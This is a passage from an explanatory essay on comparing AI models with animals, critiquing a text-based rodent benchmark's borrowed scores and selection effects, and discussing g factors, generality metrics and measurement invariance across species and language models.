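Suppose six chimpanzees learned to steer through the Animal-AI arena on a touchscreen and received real food when they reached a sphere. They would face the same layouts and pass mark as an AI agent. The tester could compare their routes and mistakes with the agent's, and could add a control condition for both. A claim that the agent passed more hidden-food tests than these chimpanzees would be based on scores from the same tests, so the tester would not need to argue that a simulated wall is equivalent to a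 real one.

But a shared apparatus can still be unfair. A screen may suit an agent that has only ever seen pixels much better than it suits an ape, just as it seems to have suited the children who played video games. Bitterman's point about hunger applies here too. *Just aware enough* favours adapting the task to each subject and recommends a battery of tasks, so that one badly adapted test can't decide the result.

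Testing the same chimpanzees in a real copy of the arena would also help. If they solved the detours there but failed them on the screen, the screen would be the likely cause, and an AI system's higher score on the screen would be weak evidence that it was better at detours. If their results matched, researchers would have much better reason to treat the simulation as a substitute for the laboratory. Researchers could start with children, who are easier to recruit, by giving them the hook tasks with a real hook.

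## Comparing a model with published animal scores

Researchers can take animals' scores from published studies instead of putting rats or chimpanzees through the same apparatus as an AI system, which is slow and expensive. Bugaud did this for CheeseBench in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.7%, the rodents averaged 78.9%, and an agent that chose its moves at random averaged 38.0%. Whether Claude's lead of 7.8 percentage points over the rodents is meaningful depends on where the two averages came from.

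### Nine tasks and one prompt

The tasks are standard ones from rodent laboratories. The last column gives the success rate that Bugaud assigned to trained animals.

| Task | What the animal has to do | Rodent value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morris water maze | Swim to a hidden platform | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the one escape hole among several | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach a goal through a star of corridors | 80% |
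| T-maze | Choose the arm it was not sent into before | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Empty four baited arms out of eight without going back | 70% |
| Delayed non-match to sample | Wait, then choose the option that differs from the sample | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Press the correct lever | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Change compartments when a signal warns of a shock | 70% |
| Conditioned place preference | Spend more time in the chamber where it got a reward | 75% |

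The model gets the same prompt for all nine. The prompt gives general advice: repeat whatever brought a positive reward, keep track of position and test hypotheses. The model can send up to eight moves in one reply.

### The water maze, from pool to text

*Comparison of Neurological Function in Males and Females from Two Substrains* describes a typical water maze for mice. The researchers used white paint to cloud the water in a pool 122 cm across. For the first six days, an orange ball on a pole marked the platform, and curtains hid the rest of the room. The researchers then removed the ball and opened the curtains, so that a mouse could find the platform only by its position relative to distant objects. Each mouse had four swims a day for six days, with a limit of 60 seconds per swim. On the seventh day, the researchers removed the platform and measured where the mouse searched.

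The marked platform is a control. *Dietary arachidonic acid increases deleterious effects of amyloid-β oligomers on learning abilities*, which used a similar pool, explains that swims to a visible platform come first to check that the mice can see and swim well enough. This stage does not test their memory for places.

In CheeseBench, the pool becomes a round arena drawn in text characters, and the mouse becomes an arrow that moves one square at a time. The "hidden" platform is a visible symbol on the map. Bugaud points this out and reports that a simple program that looks for a goal symbol and takes the shortest route to it succeeds every time. A language model has to learn what the symbol means, but after reaching the platform once, it can go straight to the symbol on every later trial. It may infer the meaning even earlier if its training data included descriptions of many text games.

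The text task is therefore much closer to the control than to the test. The 85% figure used for comparison is an estimate for mice that could not see the platform.

The star maze has the same flaw. In *Complementary Roles of the Hippocampus and the Dorsomedial Striatum* (Fouquet, Babayan and colleagues, 2013), mice swam past three choice points to a hidden platform. A mouse could navigate by its surroundings or by remembering the sequence of turns, and a final trial showed which strategy it preferred. The text version shows where the goal is, so a model doesn't need either strategy.

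### Where the rodent values come from

No rodent took any of the nine text tasks. Bugaud used published learning curves to estimate what share of trials would have met a pass mark by the end of training.

A published average often isn't enough to work out the success rate. Suppose ten swims take 20 seconds on average, with a limit of 60 seconds. Every swim may have taken 20 seconds, which is a success rate of 100%, or eight may have taken 10 seconds and two run out of time, which is a rate of 80%. Telling these cases apart requires the results of the individual swims. Even with those, someone would have to decide how many squares on a text map equal a minute of swimming.

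The shuttle-box value is the easiest to check. The article number in Bugaud's table leads to *Long-term moderate treadmill exercise promotes stress-coping strategies in male and female rats* (Lalanza, Sanchez-Roige and colleagues, 2015). Some of the rats had 32 weeks of treadmill exercise before the test. In the test, each rat had five sessions of 30 trials, with a ten-second warning before each shock.

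The treadmill males avoided an average of 105.6 out of 150 shocks, which is the 70% in the table. But that figure covers all five sessions, including the first, when the rats were still learning. In the third session the same males avoided about 82%, and they stayed near that level. Females in every group avoided 27 to 29 out of 30 shocks by the fourth session, or 90% to 97%. Males that had not exercised averaged 53% over the whole experiment. The rodent score for this task could therefore be almost anywhere from 53% to 97%, depending on the rats and the session. Using the trained females' 93% instead would raise the rodent average from 78.9% to 81.5% and cut Claude's lead by a third.

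Other values have different problems. The radial-maze figure is listed under a strain of mouse, but its source, *Use of an Eight-arm Radial Water Maze* (2013), tested rats. They swam to escape platforms instead of collecting food, and the aim was to compare the errors of rats injured as newborns with those of uninjured rats. The 80% figure for delayed non-match to sample is the score rats had to reach in training on an easy version with a short delay, so it is closer to a minimum than to a typical score.

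Bugaud's software package lists the same nine values but credits five of them to different articles. In the package, rats reach 70% in the shuttle box at session ten, not session five. The package cites another study for this value, and the main text of the paper cites a third. Estimates taken from different learning curves would rarely agree to the percentage point, so it is safer to read these values as round guesses about how trained rodents usually perform. Bugaud's own description of them as "order-of-magnitude reference points" is similar.

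The average also doesn't represent any one kind of animal. It combines scores for two strains of mouse and two of rat, from separate laboratories, and a strain that does well in one maze may do badly in another.

If each of the nine values has a standard error of ten points and the errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 10/√9, or 3.3 points. Claude's average has a standard error of about 3.6 points if its 90 trials were independent. The standard error of the difference is then 4.9 points, so the 95% interval for Claude's lead runs from about −2 to 17 points. The ten-point figure is an assumption, but the shuttle box data suggest that it is not too high.

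### The best of three views

CheeseBench can draw each task as a map from above, as a smaller map centred on the agent, or as a rough first-person scene built from text characters. In the comparison with Claude, each model's score is its highest across the three views, with ten trials per view.

Taking the best result raises the score even if all three views are equally hard. A model with a true success rate of 80% has a 38% chance of getting nine or ten right in a set of ten trials. With three sets, the chance that at least one goes that well is 76%. On average, the best of the three sets comes out at about 90%, ten points above the model's true rate. The rodents' scores were not raised this way, because nobody tested them in three mazes and kept the best score.

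Using one view lowers the models' scores by 5 to 15 points. Claude would then score between about 72% and 82%, and a drop of more than 7.8 points would put it below the rodent value. Some of the drop may be a real effect of the view, because a model can read one format more accurately than another. Choosing the format a model reads best is reasonable, as long as the score then comes from new trials.

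A random agent ignores what it sees, so if its score rises when the tester takes the best of three views, the rise must come from luck. The random agent averaged 32.1% in Bugaud's runs with only the map from above, and 38.0% in the comparison with Claude. Taking the best of three views would produce a rise like this, but so could other differences between the runs.

Even without any selection, the lead is uncertain. If we treat the model's 86.7% as 78 successes in 90 independent trials (nine tasks with ten trials each), all with the same chance of success, the 95% interval is about 78% to 92%, which just includes the rodent value. But trials on one task share a maze and possibly the model's notes, so they probably contain less information than independent trials, and the interval should be wider. Differences in difficulty between the tasks would narrow it somewhat.

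### One model, from 20% to 57%

Bugaud also tested six open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. With the map from above, the best of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 52.6%. Bugaud then changed one interface setting at a time and ran this model again:

| Setting | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Sees only its latest observation and reply | 57.0% |
| Sees the last ten | 26.7% |
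| Sends up to four moves per reply | 51.9% |
| Sends up to 16 moves per reply | 20.0% |
| Receives a prompt to reason step by step | 31.9% |

The range from 20% to 57% is almost five times Claude's lead over the rodents. Choosing 16 moves at once would hurt the model's performance because it has to commit to all of them before it sees the result of the first.

Some of the other differences may be noise. Four of these runs seem to have used the usual settings (five past observations, eight moves, the ordinary prompt), and their scores were 31.1%, 41.5%, 45.9% and 46.7%. With 135 trials per run, that 15.6-point spread is somewhat more than chance alone would usually produce. The spread also undermines Bugaud's conclusion that reasoning step by step hurts performance, because the score with that prompt, 31.9%, was slightly above the lowest of these four.

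Two of the six models did worse than a random agent, at 21.9% and 25.9%. A subject that had learned nothing should do about as well as chance, so something other than a failure to learn lowered their scores. The smallest model sometimes gave replies that the software couldn't read, and a model can also get stuck repeating a useless move, which a random agent won't do for long. Those two scores are poor evidence of what the models could have learned with a better interface.

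### What survives the audit

The differences between models on the radial maze are informative even without the rodent values, because every model faced the same eight arms drawn in the same characters. None of the six open-weight models scored above 5% in the maze, though the largest reached 94% in the operant chamber. An agent can press a lever by repeating what worked last time, but in the maze it has to remember where it has been over 20 or more steps. The low scores could come from poor memory or from poor use of the notes, and Bugaud says the result describes the model together with its interface.

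The finding that the leading models learned avoidance poorly in the shuttle box is also somewhat credible. Taking the best of three views raises scores, so a low score is more believable than a high one. The text version of the task can also be solved, since the small reinforcement-learning agent solved it completely and one of the open-weight models reached 95%.

The interface may still be causing the poor result. A model that sends eight moves at once could miss a warning that appears after the second move and take the shock before it receives the map again. Limiting it to one move per reply would test this. If the model still failed to cross, it would be much more likely that it hadn't connected the signal with the shock.

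Bugaud's own caveats are sound, namely that the platform was visible, the rodent scores were borrowed from published studies, and the animals and models had different amounts of training. The difference in training favours the rodents, which had practised for days, while the models had a single run. The first release of the software had a bolder title, "Do Vision-Language Models Exhibit Rodent-Level Cognition?", which Bugaud later dropped. The paper does not support quoting 86.7% against 78.9% as proof that Claude has overtaken rodents.

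### Borrowed scores from other species

Similar comparisons with other animals seem to be rare. Monk, Meyer and Ngo (2024), in *Language Models Do Not Possess the Uniquely Human Cognitive Ability*, used relational matching, in which the subject has to match a relation instead of an object. If the sample is AA, the right answer is BB, not CD, because AA and BB are both pairs of identical items. Six language models, including GPT-4, failed. Monk and colleagues tested no animals and relied on earlier studies, which they summarise as showing that people pass easily and animals consistently fail.

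Using a published failure requires much less precision than using a published score of 78.9%, since nobody has to convert seconds or errors into a percentage. But a failure is even less useful for ranking, because two subjects that both score at chance may differ greatly in ability, as may two that both get full marks. The models also received written instructions and two worked examples, while animals have to learn the rule from rewards. When the researchers explained the rule in full, GPT-4 repeated it correctly and still chose the wrong pair, so perhaps it had trouble applying the rule rather than finding it. These models date from 2023 or very early 2024, and current ones may well pass.

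### A better comparison with rats

The shuttle box would be a good place to start because the rat has to respond to a signal, and text can convey a signal more faithfully than it can convey a pool. There is also plenty of animal data. *Heterogeneity in signaled active avoidance learning* draws on 267 rats, 186 of which had five days of training. With each rat's trial-by-trial record, a tester could score rats and models by the same rule and see where a model falls among the fast and slow learners, instead of comparing it with an average.

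The model's training should also match the animals'. If the rats had 30 trials a day for five days, the model should have five blocks of 30 trials and keep its notes between blocks. The tester can then compare the first sessions with each other, and likewise the last. The model should also have the same preliminary training. In *PKMζ Maintains Spatial, Instrumental, and Classically Conditioned Long-Term Memories*, rats had two ten-minute sessions in a radial maze with food in every arm before the main training. The researchers also wiped the maze with alcohol between trials and rotated it every day to discourage the rats from using marks or smells inside it. For a model, the tester could move the maze to a different part of the text grid and change the symbols.

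Both the animal scores and the model's score need a chance level for comparison. A restless rat will sometimes cross during the warning signal without having learned anything, and the crossings that Lalanza and colleagues counted between trials show roughly how often this happens. In the last session, treadmill males crossed 6.6 times in 30 pauses of 40 seconds. At that rate, a rat that ignored the signal would still cross during about 5% of the ten-second warnings. Treadmill females crossed 21.8 times in their third session, which gives about 17%. The tester can likewise count the model's crossings when there is no signal, and run a random agent as well.

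Chance levels also differ between tasks, which affects any average. In the T-maze, an animal that guesses is right half the time. In the radial maze, a rat that picks arms at random will visit all four baited arms without a repeat only about 9% of the time (4/4 × 3/4 × 2/4 × 1/4). One common correction divides a subject's lead over chance by the largest lead possible. This lowers the rodents' T-maze score from 80% to 60% and their radial maze score from 70% to 67%, so the radial maze score becomes the higher of the two.

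For the water maze, the map should hide the platform until the agent is standing on it, and there should be landmarks outside the arena. The visible platform can stay as a control for both the model and the animals. The last trial should have no platform, to distinguish an agent that has learned the location, and will search there, from one that has only learned to look for the platform's symbol.

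Finally, before testing begins, the tester should fix the interface and decide how large a lead would count. Each condition should be repeated several times. If one model with fixed settings avoided more shocks than most of the 186 rats when compared session by session, after allowing for chance, it would be reasonable to say that the model learned this kind of avoidance better than those rats did.

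## Moving from separate tasks to a judgement of generality

A fair shuttle-box experiment would show only how well a model learns avoidance. People who say that AI is smarter than a rat are usually making a claim about general ability, which they have to infer from scores on separate tasks. Psychologists have tried to do this for people for about a century, by checking whether those who score well on one test also tend to score well on others. Researchers have since applied the same method to mice, birds, primates and language models.

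### How a g factor comes out of test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The g factor summarises this tendency. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that it typically explains about 40% of the variance in people's test performance. It also predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than narrower abilities do.

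In 2003 Matzel and colleagues looked for a similar factor in mice. According to *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013), they gave 56 mice five tasks, in which the animals had to learn to fear a signal, avoid a punished action, keep track of their own route, tell odours apart, and find their way to a goal. They used genetically varied mice because near-identical animals would have differed too little to produce useful correlations.

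*Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, a later mouse study, sets out the calculation for a set of tasks like this:

1. Score each mouse on each task by how fast it learned.
2. Correlate every pair of tasks across the mice. Five tasks make ten pairs.
3. Run a principal components analysis on the correlations. This finds the weighted sum of the five scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between mice. If all the weights are positive, the sum is a candidate for a general factor.
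4. Give each mouse a factor score. This is roughly its average standing among the other mice, with more weight on the tasks most closely tied to the factor.

Matzel's mice showed positive correlations across the tasks, and one factor explained 38% of the variation. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* reports 41% to 42% in two further groups of 30 mice.

These percentages look very close to the human figure, but they depend on the number of tasks. If every pair of *k* tasks has the same correlation *r*, the first component explains this share of the variance:

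(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With five tasks, 38% corresponds to a correlation between tasks of only about 0.23. With ten tasks, the same correlation would give about 30%. Five uncorrelated tasks would still give 20%, and somewhat more in a small sample, because the analysis uses whichever combination of tasks varies most. A correlation of 0.23 means a mouse's speed on one task accounts for only about 5% of the variation in speed on another.

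### Weak correlations in other animals

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, 2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities in animals. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95% interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They interpreted this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, and warned that methods for compressing many scores into a few factors can give spurious results when misapplied.

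This hardly contradicts the mouse study. If five tasks all correlated at 0.185, the first component would explain about 35% of the variance, close to Matzel's 38%. The same modest pattern looks stronger when reported as a share of variance than as an average correlation.

*Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) found that a first component explained 41% of the variance in wild magpies' performance, although no two tasks were significantly correlated. A reader who saw only the 41% would think magpies had a g factor as strong as the human one.

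Results from other species are mixed. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* argues for something like g in pigeons. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, the first component explained only 20.4% of the variance and gave no support for g. Even laboratory mice don't always show it. Locurto and colleagues gave mice a broad set of tests in the same year as Matzel's study, and scores on some tasks were negatively related to scores on the rest.

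*General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, notes that the choice of tasks can change the estimate and that tests can correlate simply because they all use the same mechanism. All five of Matzel's tasks involve learning, so a mouse that forms associations quickly should do well on every one. Matzel's laboratory named the factor "general learning ability", a narrower claim than general intelligence.

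A contextual variable shared across tests could also produce a common factor. If some mice are calmer than others in any apparatus, they may learn faster in all of them. For this reason, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats the common factor in its dogs as purely statistical until it can be tied to something outside the tests. The outside measures were the dogs' tendency to explore and their liking for new things. These are a sensible start, but a dog that likes exploring may just be keener on the apparatus.

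### Why a factor within a species need not hold between species

A mouse's factor score describes its standing among the other mice in the sample, so it can't be compared with a rat's. The pattern of correlations may not carry over to differences between species either. Suppose a researcher tests three birds from each of two species on memory for places and for colours, and scores them out of ten:

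| | Place memory | Colour memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species 1 | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Species 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |

Within each species, the bird with the best place memory also has the best colour memory, and the correlation between the two is 1. When the researcher pools all six birds, the correlation is −0.81. Each species has a strong general factor, but neither species is better than the other in general.

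Sauce and Matzel help explain why this can happen by separating the causes of a trait from the causes of differences in it. People get scurvy because their diet lacks vitamin C and because the human body can't make its own. Everyone shares the genetic defect, so only diet explains why one person gets scurvy and another doesn't. But most other mammals can make vitamin C, so the defect explains why humans are prone to scurvy and those mammals aren't. Likewise, whatever makes one mouse learn faster than another may have nothing to do with how mice differ from monkeys.

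To find a factor between species, researchers need scores from many species. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, collected published experiments on 24 genera of primates. These covered nine kinds of problem, such as detours, tool use, picking the odd one out and remembering where food was hidden. Within each of 30 experimental procedures, they ranked the genera that had taken part. They then fitted a model in which a genus's performance has three parts:

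performance = general ability + special advantage at this kind of problem + error

A model based on general ability alone correctly predicted 194 of 229 comparisons between two genera, or 84.7%. Adding the special advantages did not increase that number. Great apes did better than every other group of primates, while most of the remaining groups did not reliably differ from one another. Counting each animal only once left 166 comparisons, and the model still got 88.6% of them right.

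The 84.7% is somewhat inflated, because the model was predicting the same rankings it had been fitted to, and the researchers had left out procedures in which the genera did not differ. Some samples were also tiny. One memory procedure that ranked 12 genera included only one orangutan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla. But small samples are very unlikely to have favoured the great apes by chance across so many kinds of problem.

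It is harder to say what the apes are better at. All the problems relied on vision, nearly all needed some manual skill, and none was social. Deaner and colleagues argue that manual skill can't explain most of the results, since animals first had to show that they could uncover the food. They also accept that separate abilities may have evolved together, which would produce the same rankings without a general ability.

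Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species by counting reports of innovation, learning from others, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food, rather than using test scores. One component explained more than 65% of the variance. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* includes this measure alongside Deaner's and describes it as based on ecologically relevant behaviour. Using reports avoids unfamiliar laboratory tasks, but the number of reports depends on how closely people have watched a species and what they expected to see.

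Chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchins account for 96% of the recorded cases of tool use in primates, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*. They still lead when the counts are corrected for the amount of research on each species. But this correction doesn't remove every bias, because an observer may more readily describe a chimpanzee's behaviour as deception than a lemur's.

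Studies that gave several species the same tests have provided less support for a single factor. *A Modular Mind?* describes work in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons differed on only some kinds of task. One factor was also not enough to explain the differences among individual chimpanzees. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues found that children outperformed chimpanzees only on the social tasks, and took this as evidence against the general intelligence hypothesis.

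### One general intelligence or many separate skills

Burkart and colleagues argue that recent studies are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but they do not treat a g factor as sufficient evidence of it. In people, the factor is also closely related to working memory and predicts success outside the test, and animal researchers need to find comparable links. They say that rodent studies increasingly meet such criteria, but that researchers studying primates and birds have barely tried to meet them.

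The rival view is that an animal's mind consists of separate adaptations, often called modules, each shaped by a recurring problem. For example, a digger wasp measures a hole before putting its larva and some prey inside. If it is interrupted at any point, it has to restart the whole sequence. The behaviour looks clever but lacks the flexibility people associate with intelligence. Evolution could plausibly add such modules one at a time, so Burkart and colleagues take a mind made of modules as the null model against which to test general intelligence.

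They answer that animals have both. Some specialised skills develop automatically, while others become automatic through learning and practice. A skill of the second kind looks like a module in an adult but depended on general learning when the animal was young. If that is right, very uneven adult scores are only weak evidence against general intelligence.

Bräuer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that there is no "one cognition". They hold that skills such as using tools, following a pointing finger and taking another's perspective evolved separately in response to particular physical and social conditions, which is why these skills appear in distantly related species. An animal may be exceptional at one and poor at the rest.

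The two sides could agree about most of the data, since Burkart's mixture allows for specialists and Bräuer and colleagues accept that some skills may overlap. They differ over what to assume before testing. Bräuer's caution is more appropriate for a ranking claim, which assumes that abilities correlate across the particular species being compared. Deaner's results support that assumption for great apes and other primates on visual problems, but not for rats and cats, and still less for rats and language models.

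A g factor also doesn't have to come from a single underlying ability. Burkart and colleagues describe a model by van der Maas and colleagues in which mental abilities start out independent and then strengthen each other. For example, a child with a good memory learns more words, and the words then make other things easier to remember. The scores end up correlated even though there was no general ability at the start.

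### Factors among language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed scores from 591 models on 12 tests. The scores correlated positively and yielded a strong general factor. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Burnell and colleagues (2023) had instead found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

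More recent data favour a single factor, at least for popular benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, far more than a single factor explains in people or mice.

This doesn't mean that language models have more general intelligence than people. A factor describes the differences within a sample, and models differ enormously in size and in the computing power used to train them. Among children aged 5 to 15, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. The correlation would mostly disappear in a class of ten-year-olds.

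Suppose that size and training budget together contribute three units of variance to every benchmark, and that a separate skill contributes one unit to each. Any two benchmarks would then correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and one factor would explain 75% of the variance, the same as in the real data. Among models with equal size and budget, the correlation would be zero. Scale alone could therefore produce the real figure, though it may have other causes.

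Shared training data could also strengthen the common factor in benchmark scores. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train new models on the outputs of older ones. Adding more mathematics and computer code to the training data may raise several benchmark scores at once. Developers also tune their models for the popular benchmarks, which overlap in content. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret the strong factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

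If larger models are better at everything, size could be seen as a cause of general ability rather than a confound. That view is reasonable when choosing between models, since the factor helps predict how a model will do on another benchmark of the same kind. But the factor doesn't show how far the ability extends beyond such benchmarks. To find out, researchers could train models with the same amount of compute on different data and see whether those that do better on one kind of task still do better on the others.

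Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average on these tests correlated strongly (0.86) with their average on standard benchmarks. But the image version of one test, in which the model has to find the missing piece of a pattern, hardly correlated with the benchmarks (0.09). Ten models are too few for much confidence in either number. Still, the low correlation is a reason not to assume that a factor found mostly in text benchmarks covers images, let alone the tasks usually given to rats, which are even less like those benchmarks.

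### Equal totals, different generality

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure whether a particular system is general, which factor analysis can't do. By this measure, a fully general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. That level may be low, so a system that can do all sorts of simple tasks but no hard ones is very general but not very capable.

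Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a system solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

Next, weight each success by its difficulty:

*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

The spread and the generality are then:

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/*S*

If the system solves every task up to difficulty Ψ and none harder, *M* equals Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. If it solves some hard tasks but fails easier ones, *M* is higher, which increases the spread and lowers generality.

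Here are two invented systems, each of which has tried ten tasks at each of four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | System A solves | System B solves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 to 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |
| Capability | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spread | 0.63 | 1.90 |
| Generality | 1.58 | 0.53 |

Using the midpoint of each level, system A has an *M* of 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.2 and a spread of √(4.4 − 4), or 0.63. System B has an *M* of 3.8 and a spread of √(7.6 − 4), or 1.90. Their totals are equal, but A is three times as general because its spread is a third of B's.

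System B solves four of the hardest tasks and A solves none, so a user who needed those four would prefer B. But a task's difficulty predicts A's result fairly well and B's hardly at all.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a real case like this when people and computer programs had to continue series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the 48 people, because they solved some hard series of that kind and failed easy series with other patterns. On another benchmark, however, simple reinforcement-learning agents were more general than people of similar capability.

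Unlike a g factor, this measure works for a single system. Adding a hundred copies of system B to a sample would change the correlations between tasks and therefore the g factor. System A's generality would stay the same, provided that task difficulty is based on the task's own features and not on how many subjects fail it.

The measure also helps with ranking. If two systems are both perfectly general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves, so dominance gives a total order among such systems instead of the usual partial one. This works only if the same scale of difficulty suits both systems.

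### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Capability and generality, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate them, describe what a system can already do. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In a much simplified form, the contribution of each task is:

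generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty increases as the test situations differ more from those the system met in training. A system scores higher if it reaches a given skill with less built-in knowledge and less practice.

Suppose two systems both reach system A's results, one after ten practice trials per task and the other after 10,000. They have the same capability and generality, but by Chollet's measure the quick learner is far more intelligent if both began with the same prior knowledge. A quick learner that has not yet practised may still have low capability.

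This measure is close to what many people mean by intelligence, and it would suit animals, since so much of comparative psychology is about learning. But it requires dividing by a system's prior knowledge and experience, and there is no common unit for a rat's evolved brain, its months of life and a model's pretraining. Chollet built a set of grid puzzles around basic ideas such as objects and counting, and avoided the problem by limiting fair comparisons to systems with similar prior knowledge, which a rat and a language model don't have.

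Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that their own measure could also apply to learning, with difficulty depending on how much exploration, information or teaching a system gets. That would combine the two approaches, but researchers would again need to measure the amount of help on a scale that works for both subjects.

### When equal scores mean equal ability

Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, which *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines as measuring the same construct in the same way across groups. A rat and a model with the same level of an ability should have the same chance of passing each test of it. If they do, equal scores mean equal ability. A test item that is unfairly hard for one group shows what psychologists call differential item functioning.

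Suppose that rats score 50 + 10*a* on a maze test, where *a* is ability, but models score 40 + 10*a* because having to read a text map lowers their scores by ten points. If a rat and a model both score 70, the model has the higher ability, 3 compared with the rat's 2.

Scores alone can't distinguish models with a one-unit handicap on every item from models with no handicap but one unit less ability, because both would get exactly the same results. Testers usually look for unfair items by matching members of two groups on total score and then checking whether any item is still harder for one group. This method finds items that stand out from the rest, so it misses a handicap that is the same on every item. A lower score could therefore still reflect a handicap rather than less ability, which is the kind of explanation Macphail's null hypothesis relied on.

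Finding a general factor in both groups isn't enough either. The factor in Matzel's mice came from learning tasks, and the factor in language models came from benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The two sets of tests share no items. Even if mice and models could take the same tests and both showed one strong factor, it could have different causes in each. Ye and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether a construct means the same thing for a language model as for a person, which they call construct equivalence.

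### A different order of difficulty for rats and models

The generality measure has its own version of this problem. Imagine four tasks of increasing difficulty for a rat:

| Task | Rat | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch food that is in view | Pass | Fail |
| Go round a barrier to reach food | Pass | Fail |
| Remember 12 places already visited | Fail | Pass |
| Remember 40 places already visited | Fail | Pass |

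If each task takes up one unit of difficulty, both subjects have a capability of 2. The rat passes only the two easiest tasks, so it is perfectly general. The model passes only the two hardest. Its *M* is 6, its spread is √(12 − 4) = 2.83, and its generality is 0.35, the lowest possible for that capability.

The memory tasks are easy for a model that keeps a written record but steers badly. If the tester puts them first, the model is rated perfectly general and the rat's generality falls to 0.35, even though neither subject has done anything different.

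Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend getting difficulty from the task itself, for example from the number of things to remember. This works within one kind of task, since remembering 40 places should be harder than remembering 12 for both subjects. But it gives no way to work out how many places are as hard as one barrier. The tester could instead call a task hard if most subjects fail it, but then the order of difficulty depends on who takes part. The barrier would count as easy in a group of 90 rats and ten models, but hard in a group of ten rats and 90 models.

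Even within one kind of task, the obvious measure of difficulty may not suit the animal. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which ten rats had to tell a new odour from ones they had already met, with up to 72 to remember. The rats' accuracy declined slightly and gradually as the number of odours grew, rather than dropping sharply as it would if their memory had a fixed capacity. Their average generality was 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that success doesn't depend on difficulty. The rats may have been erratic, or the number of odours may not be what makes the task hard for a rat.

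What is hard for language models also differs from what is hard for people. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People's main difficulty was remembering which boxes they had opened, and with a record of past moves they scored 0.98 out of 1. The models always had that record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version when they had to read the boxes from an image. Across the conditions of this test and a card-sorting test, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had roughly the same difficulties as people. The other eight models' results were either unrelated to people's or negatively correlated with them.

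People wrote the text that these models learned from, so a rat's order of difficulty probably doesn't match the models' any better than a person's does.

### Whether any present method is good enough

The closest existing case is probably a study of object recognition by Rajalingham and colleagues, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also reanalysed. It used the same kind of task for 1,472 people, five macaques and six image-recognition networks: after being shown a distorted picture of an object, they had to choose which of two objects it had shown. The degree of distortion provided a common scale of difficulty.

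People had the highest capability and generality. A network called GoogLeNet v3 came second on both, ahead of the macaques. But on the easiest pictures, people and macaques always got more than 60% right, where guessing would give 50%, and none of the networks did. The network's higher overall scores therefore don't show its weakness on the tasks that a general system should find trivial.

This evidence supports a claim about recognising distorted pictures, and the networks tested are now old. The range of difficulty was narrow and the analysis used group results, so the evidence can't show that a given level of distortion is equally hard for a macaque and a network of equal ability. It also doesn't cover memory, planning or learning.

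No present method meets the condition for general ability across animals and AI. A factor analysis would need large samples of both groups on the same tasks. The generality measure needs an order of task difficulty that holds for both groups, and Chollet's measure needs a common unit for evolution, experience and training. Repeating these methods with newer models would not meet any of these requirements.

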